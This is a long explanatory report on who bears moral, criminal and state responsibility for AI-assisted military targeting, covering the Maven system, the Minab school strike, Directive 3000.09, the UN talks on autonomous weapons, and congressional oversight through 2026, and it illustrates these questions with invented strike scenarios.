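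AI adds people to the chain that leads to a strike. Some of them, such as those who label training images, work outside the armed forces and may never hear of the strikes they contributed to. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that more complex systems make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

AI also extends the consequences of a single decision to many strikes. A tired analyst who mistakes a copied report for fresh evidence spoils one folder, but a ranking program with the same fault may spoil every folder that contains a copy. The engineer's choice to delay a repair is therefore more serious than any one strike suggests. Knowing about the fault also matters more, because someone who knows can prevent many mistakes at once.

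Software can make it easier in one respect to determine who is responsible, because a complete log records details of each person's part that the officers involved may have forgotten a year later.

### Taking responsibility in advance

If control is hard to establish after a strike, a person of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*.

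If a minister agreed in advance to take the blame for wrongful strikes, the victims' families would know whom to address, and she would have a strong reason to ask about error rates before the war. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If a retired teacher volunteered to answer for every strike, nobody would think her guilty of any of them. The arrangement secures accountability, and it may prompt the minister to acquire the knowledge and control that would make it fair to blame her. Without them, blaming her would be unfair even though she had agreed to it.

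A more demanding version of the idea treats the decision as a moral gambit. The people who design, buy and use a weapon must understand that it may do things nobody foresaw, and must voluntarily accept blame for those things as a judgement on their own character. No superior can order them to accept it. The proposal's defenders would permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because someone who uses a lethal one gambles with other people's lives.

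That restriction would also seem to rule out artillery, which puts everyone near the target at risk. A defender of the restriction could reply that a gunner at least chooses what to aim at, whereas an autonomous weapon may select the wrong person. An officer using a decision-support system is closer to the gunner in this respect, because she chooses the target, though she may be badly wrong about who is there.

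### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what must be true before a strike for people to be responsible after it. They answer with an account of meaningful human control, which is control by people who have the understanding, time and authority to change what a system does. Campaigners and diplomats were already using the phrase, but policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what it required.

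The account adapts a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen the process to include machines and other people, and derive two conditions from the broader theory.

The first condition is *tracking*, which means that what the system does must vary with the facts and with the moral reasons of the people behind it. One can test this by asking what would happen if the facts were different. If there were children at the target, for instance, would the system detect them, and would the plan change? One example of failure is a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which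 it got wrong because it was tracking the snow and not the animal.

The warehouse would have scored 86 with or without a clinic upstairs, so the software alone did not track the most important fact. But the condition applies to the whole system, which includes the staff. If the commander had opened the video, seen the queue and refused the strike, the commander and the software together would have responded correctly.

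The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in responsibility that arises when these two kinds of understanding are split between people. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders know that they will answer for it but overestimate what it can do.

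The published accounts of Minab resemble this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, but some staff reportedly expected Maven to check it. If both reports are accurate, the people who understood the software's limits may not have been those who had to answer for the strike.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing targeting procedures can guarantee tracing. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Requiring the general to understand all this doesn't ensure that she can, so they call for better training as well as better design. They also suggest simplifying the surroundings, as a city might by giving self-driving cars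 separate lanes. A military could similarly limit AI to nominating ships at sea or depots far from houses.

An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has meaningful human control and is to blame. The same applies to Gaza. If commanders approved a list that they believed was 10 per cent wrong, understood what that meant for the people on it and knew they would have to answer for it, there was no responsibility gap. The moral question would then be whether they were entitled to accept that many mistakes.

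The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system should follow, or how reliably. Two people can agree on what a program does and still disagree about whether it is under control, because one thinks a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable and the other does not. The conditions help an investigator find out who understood what, but how much risk is acceptable remains a moral and political question.

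### Blame for the person nearest the machine

The danger in the gap argument is that nobody will be to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described the opposite danger, that people will blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. She calls such an operator a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

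The philosopher John Danaher gives a reason to expect this. As Kneer and Christen summarise his argument, people who see a harm want to punish someone, and if nobody deserves punishment, there will be a "retribution gap" between what they want and what is fair. They may then choose an innocent person to punish. Kneer and Christen distinguish such honest mistakes from deliberate manipulation, in which a company or another interested party directs the blame at a convenient target.

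In the warehouse case, blaming the commander is fair because she had the video and could have taken the time to watch it. But if she had 20 seconds, a screen without video, and a superior who reprimanded anyone who refused a target, an inquiry that blamed her alone would make her a moral crumple zone. It would be equally wrong to conclude that nobody was responsible, because the superior who set those conditions could have changed them.

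This is also a reason to be cautious about the phrase "human error", which officials applied to Minab. The phrase may well be accurate, but it draws attention to whoever handled the target last, and no junior officer decided to shorten the timetable or cut civilian-protection staff.

Officers can misuse the idea of the crumple zone too. An officer who had ten minutes with the original images cannot escape blame by pointing out that she was the last human in the chain.

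### Are some gaps acceptable?

The word "gap" covers several failures. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four, which Kneer and Christen summarise. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | All five people have a complete excuse |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain how the result came about | Nobody can work out why the building scored 86 |
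| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens from a public body | The military will not say whether software proposed the target |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to do it | The engineer thinks that old labels are the military's concern, and the commander thinks that the software checks them |

Closing one of the four gaps may leave the others open. People can use a good log to explain the score even if nobody deserves blame for it, and a military can know exactly who is to blame but tell the public nothing. The gap in active responsibility matters most to the patients in the clinic, because it is the only one that people must close before the strike to save them.

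Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame for certain harms a technology causes, but think its benefits can outweigh this. In war, the argument would be that it is strange to reject a system that greatly reduces civilian deaths just because the remaining deaths are harder to blame on anyone. This is a serious objection to Sparrow, whose argument would forbid such a weapon however many lives it saved. The objection depends on evidence that the system saves lives, and nobody has published such evidence for AI targeting.

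Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps in responsibility are welcome. In a tragic choice, a person does a serious wrong whatever she decides, and leaving the choice to a machine can spare her a heavy moral burden. A commander might face such a choice if she could stop a rocket attack on a town only by bombing a depot under a clinic. But according to the published accounts, the strike on the school at Minab was not a tragic choice, because it came from a false belief about the building. And in the clinic example, sparing the commander would not help the patients' families, who, if Sparrow is right, are entitled to know who decided and why.

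Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that the practice of holding someone or something responsible can adapt to include new kinds of machine. People already respond to a failed system by demanding an explanation, correcting it or withdrawing it from use. If those responses count as holding the system responsible, a military can always find something to hold responsible after a wrongful strike.

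Correcting the software may well prevent another strike on a clinic, but it does not settle whether the commander should have watched the video or whether the general should have demanded 60 strikes a day.

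## Who can be punished or made to pay under the law?

An officer can deserve blame for a strike without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. Criminal guilt depends on what a particular person did and what she knew or intended, while under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible if it broke its obligations, no matter who in its army made the mistake.

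Another invented strike illustrates how the rules work. An army's database lists a warehouse as a rocket store, but the entry is four years old and a bakery has since moved in. An analyst nominates the building, the software scores it 86, and the commander approves the strike in 50 seconds. It kills 30 people. A satellite image from the previous week, stored on the same system, shows a shop front and delivery vans. The general above the commander had demanded 60 strikes a day, and a private company had supplied the software.

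### The duty to check

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

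"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law sets no minimum time for checking a target. If rockets were landing on the commander's troops, a 50-second look might be all she could manage. But the warehouse was a planned target, she could have opened the image with one click, and she would have lost nothing by waiting an hour. The attack therefore breached the duty to verify, even if she honestly believed the label.

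Software can make more checks feasible. If it retrieves the latest image in two seconds, an officer can hardly plead that looking for one would have taken too long. But an army may use the same software to nominate ten times as many targets, leaving nobody free to look at the images. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, identify speed and scale, system errors and cognitive biases as factors that could together lead to violations, particularly of the duty to take precautions. The duty would mean little if an army could excuse short checks by choosing a faster pace, so a court would also have to ask whether the army needed that pace.

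An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, defends these systems by arguing that Israel uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase, and that legal advisers later verify both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. That review would satisfy the duty only if the reviewers examined new evidence, not a file built on the AI's original label. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the claim that AI will improve compliance with the law with reports from Gaza of reliance on unverified outputs.

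The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) does not list failure to take precautions as a crime. The state is responsible for this breach, but a person can be punished only if a prosecutor proves a crime that the statute lists.

### Intent, recklessness and carelessness

One of those crimes is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. An officer who honestly mistakes a bakery for a rocket store does not intend to attack a civilian building, even if her mistake is unreasonable.

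Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway, is enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s, held that a "wilful" attack on civilians could be reckless but not merely negligent. The defendant in that case was Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The ICC's statute uses different words, and the court's judges have generally read its default rule on intent and knowledge as excluding recklessness.

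| What the commander knew | State of mind | Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach | At the ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had seen that it was a bakery | Intent | War crime | War crime |
| A warning said that it might now be civilian, and she dismissed it | Recklessness | Probably a war crime | Probably not, but disputed |
| She never looked at the date | Negligence | No war crime | No war crime |

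The UN mission's finding on Minab rests on recklessness, so it would be easier to defend under the first approach. The ICC is unlikely to test that finding, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member and the United States could veto a referral by the UN Security Council.

A country's own military law can punish lesser degrees of fault. American military law punishes dereliction of duty through neglect, which requires no intent to harm anyone. In practice, the response is often milder than a trial. After the 2015 strike on the medical facility in Afghanistan, the US military disciplined 16 people with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. The head of Central Command said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

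Software logs can make it easier to prove what the commander knew. If a log shows that she dismissed a warning about the four-year-old entry, a prosecutor has strong evidence of recklessness. If it shows that the screen displayed only "rocket store, 86", it supports her claim of an honest mistake, so a designer who leaves the date off the screen gives every user that defence.

Intent is harder to judge when a commander knows the error rate. Suppose she approves a target list on which she believes 10 per cent of the men are civilians. She can say that each man is probably a fighter, but if the mistakes are independent, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one of 50 strikes will target a civilian. A prosecutor could argue that she knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events, which counts as intent towards a consequence under the ICC's statute. Her lawyer would reply that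 the crime depends on whom she directed each attack against, and that every target was a suspected fighter. International courts do not appear to have settled this question for lists produced by software.

### What counts as known at the time

A court may not judge a commander by facts that emerged later. The rule is often traced to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of towns in northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were pursuing him. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him of this one, because the danger as it appeared to him at the time could have justified the order.

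The rule does not protect a commander who chose not to check the available information. When Britain joined the First Additional Protocol, it declared that it would judge commanders on the information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. By that standard, a commander is accountable for failing to check a satellite image she could have opened, but not for missing a lease that nobody had entered in any system. Lyngaas writes that a commander or her advisers must know where intelligence comes from, whether or not AI software has curated it.

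The more data a system holds, the more both sides have to argue about under this rule. The defence can argue that nobody could have looked through 179 data sources, the number Maven had in 2024. The prosecution can reply that the officer needed to look only at the newest picture of the building.

### The analyst and the general

To convict the analyst as an accomplice, a prosecutor must first prove that somebody committed a crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal also required that the accomplice knew he was assisting the crime, while the ICC's statute requires that he acted for the purpose of facilitating it. If the commander made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the analyst to assist. If the analyst knew about the bakery and concealed it, he could be guilty as the main perpetrator for using the commander as an innocent instrument. If he forgot to mention the age of the entry, he faces military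 discipline at most.

Records of what he opened would help distinguish these cases, but less so if the software had merged several entries into one and removed the date before he saw it.

The general is an obvious candidate for prosecution under the law of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The prosecutor must also prove that the general had effective control over those subordinates. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so the doctrine seems well suited to a superior who sets a reckless pace and asks no questions.

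Command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. If the commander's approval was only careless, she committed no war crime, so the general cannot be responsible for one. The software cannot count as the subordinate either, because a program cannot commit a crime.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similarly uncertain case in which a commander sends an autonomous drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks and their attacks violate the law of war, it is unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the officer who approved the original target.

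The general could also be guilty himself if he ordered attacks on buildings he knew were civilian. A quota of 60 strikes a day does not prove he knew, but his own software might help prove it. If a display showed him every morning that reviews took 50 seconds on average, and reports of dead civilians kept arriving, he could no longer claim he had no reason for suspicion. If one of his officers later approved a target despite a clear warning, a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict her of a war crime and hold him responsible for failing to prevent it.

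### Suing the software company

The ICC can try people but not companies. An employee of a company that supplies a targeting program could be tried as an accomplice. There is a precedent from 1946, when a British military court convicted two businessmen who had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because it found that they knew the SS was using it to kill people. An employee who knows only that a targeting program sometimes relies on old data knows far less than those men did.

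Families of the dead would have a better chance of proving a civil claim that the software was defective, but an American court would probably dismiss it before trial. Relatives of passengers brought such a case, *Koohi v. United States*, after Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down in 1988. They sued both the government and companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed all the claims in 1992. American law bars suits against the government over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the judges held that letting people sue the manufacturers instead would defeat the purpose of this rule.

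Military suppliers have another defence, from a 1988 Supreme Court case about a helicopter's escape hatch. A supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. A company that sells a learned model may struggle to meet the first condition, because nobody can specify in advance how the model will label every image. The company's internal messages would be important evidence for the third condition. If an engineer had reported that the ranking ignored the age of its sources, and the company had not told the army, this defence would fail, though the company could still win under the *Koohi* rule.

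The army could sue the company for breach of contract, though its own failure to update the database would weaken its case. A supplier's control over its product after delivery also matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed in June 2026, bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed. A company that discovered a dangerous fault could warn the Pentagon or offer a repair, but it could not switch the model off.

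### Why the state is easier to hold responsible

A state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do in that role, under a rule that goes back to a Hague convention of 1907. In the bakery case, a claimant would have to prove that the missile belonged to the state and that the army failed to take a feasible precaution, but not who made the decisive mistake or what anyone involved was thinking. The state also could not defend itself by blaming the software, since the army chose to rely on it.

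The claimant has to show which checks were feasible, but the state holds most of the records. The satellite image would make this easier, especially if a commercial company had sold a similar one. But if no reasonable check could have revealed the bakery, the army broke no rule and the state owes the families nothing.

Enforcing the law against a state is harder than proving a violation. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. It held in 2012 that states are immune from civil claims in other countries' courts, even for grave violations of the law of war. Bereaved families usually depend on their own government to take up their claim.

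Iran brought a case against the United States over Flight 655 in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after a US warship shot down the plane, and the United States paid 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. No court ruled on how the ship's crew had used the computer's information.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, applies before a weapon is used. Its stated purpose concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). Designers must ensure that people can still apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless the weapons meet specific exemptions (Army Recognition, *US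 DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*). People who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

The directive does not require a human to approve every attack. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the word "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation.

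Most decision-support software falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. The program that recommended the bakery, for example, cannot fire anything. The missile that hit the bakery would not need the senior review either, because it flew to coordinates that people had approved. However, the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out potential targets to an operator or rank selected ones. A ranking program inside a missile launcher can therefore be subject to the directive, while a similar one on a computer at headquarters is not.

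CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would fit Maven, where the choice of target may now depend more on the software than on the missile. But the term would need limits, or the Pentagon might have to review every database and translation program as a weapon.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum is dated 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December. The 2023 text therefore remained the latest one known. The memorandum also says that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable", but that sentence concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not targeting.

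NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of targeting doctrine, which does cover decision-support software. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

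The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require systems to record target selection data and logic, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. These records could supply much of the evidence a prosecutor would need in the bakery case. Whether they would exist for a program like Maven depends on which systems the final text covers. Congress had not passed the bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

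### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The members make decisions by consensus, so a single government can block one.

In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules after a difficult last day. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report, says the US and Russian delegations had several safeguards removed. These would have required a person to verify any AI-identified military target before a strike, and systems to work "predictably" and "reliably". The changes took about 15 hours in a session without UN cameras or outside observers, according to Bondarenko, who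 cites the same report. The two delegations each had about ten lawyers, twice as many as others, and smaller delegations could not keep up with their amendments.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva and ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN Secretary-General had wanted them to complete one by the end of 2026.

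Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. A vote there needs only a majority, so it shows broad support but cannot overcome a veto in Geneva.

Even a binding treaty might not have covered the bakery. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the talks concern weapons that attack without anyone having to approve the strike, which leaves out software that only proposes targets. The deleted requirement to verify targets and a clause in the May 2025 draft came closest to addressing the problem of a 50-second approval. The clause, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, called for measures to detect, correct or mitigate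 automation bias. Both provisions would have applied only to the weapons the talks cover.

Dorsey and Bo object to the view that decision support needs less regulation because it only aids humans. According to the Asser Institute's *The need for speed*, they doubt that human decision-making still plays as large a role in attacks that use it as governments assume.

### Enforce the law or add to it

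Many military lawyers think existing law is sufficient. It regulates attacks whatever technology an army uses, and it places its duties on people. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a human can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does even if nobody controls the particular attack. The argument is stronger for decision support, where a named officer approves the target. New rules might do harm if they implied that existing law did not already require the officer to check the target.

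The bakery case supports this view of the duties, since existing law plainly required somebody to look at the image. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because the commander probably committed no war crime unless she had seen a warning, and without her crime the case against the general largely fails. Better enforcement would lead to more disciplinary cases and perhaps more payments by states, but people still could not be convicted of a crime if they lacked the mental element it requires.

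Rebecca Crootof, who blamed the Pentagon rather than AI for Minab, has proposed a new kind of liability called war torts. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In 2016 she argued that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, so that victims would not have to prove intent or carelessness. She later extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including from lawful attacks. The families in the bakery case would then have to prove only that the state's strike caused their loss, and would not need the software's logs to do so.

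Such a system would also make rushed reviews expensive for the body that chooses them. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, cutting each review from ten minutes to 20 seconds saved about 160 hours and added 60 wrongful approvals. If each of those approvals led to a death and the state had to pay 200,000 dollars for it (an invented sum), the state would pay 12 million dollars, or 75,000 dollars for each hour saved.

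One objection is that paying for civilian deaths might make them seem acceptable to a rich state. Crootof's proposal would leave criminal law in place for deliberate killing, but a government could still pay the families and decline to investigate. Governments would also have to agree to the system, and the ones that would pay most are among those that blocked binding rules in Geneva. Strict liability would make a claim easier to prove, but the claimant would still need a court that could hear it.

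## What can parliaments, courts and the public find out about military AI?

Even a court that agreed to hear a bereaved family's claim would need records that the military keeps secret, and lawmakers, inspectors and journalists depend on the same records. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, argues that AI makes this old problem worse. In her book *The Double Black Box* (2025), the outer box is the national security secrecy that keeps outsiders from seeing what officials do. The inner box is an AI system whose results even those officials cannot fully explain.

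In the Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, which introduces her book, Deeks says outsiders need to establish whether the government acts lawfully and effectively, who answers for its mistakes, and whether it can justify its decisions. A member of Congress with a security clearance who reads the file on a strike may now find a score of 86 out of 100 where she would once have found an analyst's reasoning, and she would need an engineer's help to question the score.

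Official secrecy and the difficulty of explaining an AI system's score are separate obstacles to public knowledge, and removing one would leave the other. Which matters more depends on the case. For the strike on the school in Minab, secrecy is the larger obstacle, because the Pentagon has or could look up most of what the public still wants to know, such as who approved the strike and what the screen showed.

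### Who can look inside

Deeks goes through the institutions and people who might check the American government's use of AI. The table adds the press and congressional auditors to her list.

| Check | What it can see | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Classified briefings, budgets and the reports it orders | It relies on the executive for information and has few technical staff |
| Courts | Evidence in the cases that reach them | They must wait for a lawsuit and usually defer to the government on security |
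| Inspectors and auditors | Internal documents and interviews with staff | They can recommend changes but not order them |
| Government lawyers | Plans for a system before anyone uses it | They advise the officials whose plans they review |
| Press and campaign groups | Leaks, satellite images, court filings and official replies | They cannot force anyone to answer |
| Allies | Shared intelligence and joint operations | They often need American help and must keep its secrets |
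| Suppliers | The software and its test results | They want the contract and may not see how customers use the product |

Government lawyers can intervene earliest, by advising against using a machine-learning model for a particular task or by ruling out certain data. But Patel (2025) explains in a book review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, that these lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a private contractor trained it.

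Congress may not know which events to investigate. A missile strike on a school makes the news, but outsiders cannot see that an AI tool produced an intelligence report, or that software played a part in a strike on the wrong house. Deeks also doubts that Congress will be eager to investigate, because both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China.

American courts rarely examine targeting decisions. In 2010 the government was reportedly planning to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, and his father asked a federal court to prevent it. The judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought such decisions belonged to the elected branches, and a drone strike killed al-Awlaki the next year.

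A lawsuit that isn't about a military strike can still reveal facts about military AI. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's sworn statement about Grok's part in Maven came from a case against xAI, Grok's maker. But the facts disclosed this way depend on the dispute, and the statement's sentence about 2,000 targets does not explain how the software treated any one of them.

Journalists have found out more about individual systems, though often late. According to Just Security, a book by Katrina Manson published in March 2026 revealed that American forces used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Anyone can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses, but the act exempts properly classified material.

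Allies are a less obvious check. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a lecture in which Deeks said that allies can sometimes see behind the secrecy and have some leverage over Washington. An ally that supplies a base or intelligence can ask how the Americans will choose targets, and refuse to help if it dislikes the answer. A photograph in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* shows American personnel preparing guided bombs for a bomber at RAF Fairford in England during the Iran war. The British government could therefore have asked, but any answer it received may also be secret.

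### A notice for every use?

Deeks looks mainly to Congress for a remedy. She proposes a law on high-risk uses of AI modelled on the one for covert action, which requires the president to approve an operation in writing and inform congressional committees. She also suggests regular reports and a joint committee on AI with permanent staff, so that lawmakers would not depend entirely on the Pentagon's engineers.

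Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal institute, supports reporting but questions whether it should follow the model used for covert operations. A covert operation is an identifiable event, whereas software that supports commanders may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. If the law required a notice for each target the software helped choose, the first day of the Iran war could have produced more than 1,000 notices. Congress would have learned almost nothing new from a single notice that the Pentagon uses Maven. Lawmakers would need to decide which changes or incidents deserve their attention, and employ people who could understand the information they received.

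More reports may not help if nobody has time to write or read them carefully. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described having AI draft an annual report in five hours instead of the 200 it would take staff. Much of that time is probably clerical work that can be automated without harm. But an official who has to find out how many strikes used a system may discover that nobody counted them, while a language model can write a fluent paragraph that leaves the number out.

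Deeks also wants the executive to practise "radical transparency" about how it intends to use AI, test it and train its users. Patel thinks such statements could be boilerplate. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, is public but leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. Patel would ask for more specific disclosures. As a precedent, she cites Congress's requirement that the government review important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign surveillance for possible release. Even with passages blacked out, the published opinions let people learn how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules.

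Patel also wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices inside the government and have them answer directly to its committees. She agrees with Deeks that an independent board with access to secrets could help, but only if it had a wider remit and far more money than the existing privacy board. She thinks even the book's better ideas are too modest for the danger, though she concedes that bolder reforms may not be achievable for now.

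### Nine months of questions about Minab

The Minab strike tested these checks within a year of the book's publication. Forty-six Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 11 March 2026 to ask for a swift investigation. All but one of the party's senators signed, according to The National. More than 120 House Democrats sent their own letter the next day.

The House letter's signatories asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had then verified the target. They also asked what role AI played in legal judgements during the campaign, and at what point humans reviewed its work. Nearly two weeks later, Livingstone reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

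President Trump's public account changed. Asked about the investigation on 17 June, he said "nobody did that on purpose" and that he could have a report the next day. A week later he said of the missile, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Cooper of Central Command had told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise-missile base. The satellite images cast doubt on that description because they show a wall and separate entrances.

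By then the inquiry may have been finished. Hindustan Times' *Why are senators threatening Pete Hegseth's budget?*, published in June, cites a New York Times report that it was complete and awaiting approval from the White House, Hegseth and senior officers. But on 13 July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing". Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon counts an inquiry as open until someone signs it. That would let the people whose decisions are under examination control when Congress sees the result.

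The official was responding to a new letter from more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand. They wanted a public, unclassified version of the findings within a week, along with a plan to prevent another such strike. They wrote that, by the Iranian count of more than 175 dead, it was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed over 400 people. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quotes their argument that nothing justified withholding "an unclassified accounting of what happened". The report was still unpublished months later.

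None of these letters could compel an answer. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, and a congressional committee generally needs the agreement of its majority or its chair to issue a subpoena, which is an order to produce documents or testify.

### Cutting the defence secretary's travel money

Congress can apply more pressure by withholding money, and Republicans took part in this effort. On 10 June the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would let Hegseth spend no more than a quarter of his travel budget until he handed over certain material. Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) lists the civilian-harm investigations into Minab and three strikes in Yemen in 2025 among the committee's demands. The committee also wanted unedited video of strikes on boats that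 the military said were smuggling drugs near Latin America, and the full investigation of the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

A similar measure had become law the year before, but senators were still asking for the boat videos. Copp and Robertson report in *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* that it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the spending limit. If the earlier law held back only a quarter of the money, as Hindustan Times reports, it would have had no effect until he had spent the other three-quarters. A 75 per cent freeze would begin to restrict him about three months into the financial year if he spent at an even rate.

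Sources also disagree about what the House wanted. Hindustan Times says the House committee's version of the bill had no such freeze, while Copp and Robertson say it would have restricted 25 per cent. The freeze had not become law by mid-November because the chambers had not agreed on a final bill. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted Senator Tim Kaine at that time as expecting the bill to be resolved at the same time as defence spending.

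Handing over the investigation would satisfy the committee's demand even if the report barely mentioned software. The inquiry into the al-Qaim strike in Iraq shows this can happen, since the military could not say afterwards whether AI had helped select the target. The Minab report will probably be more useful, because officials familiar with it said staff had relied too heavily on Maven. But the House letter's questions about the software came closer to what an outsider needs to know than the condition on the travel money does.

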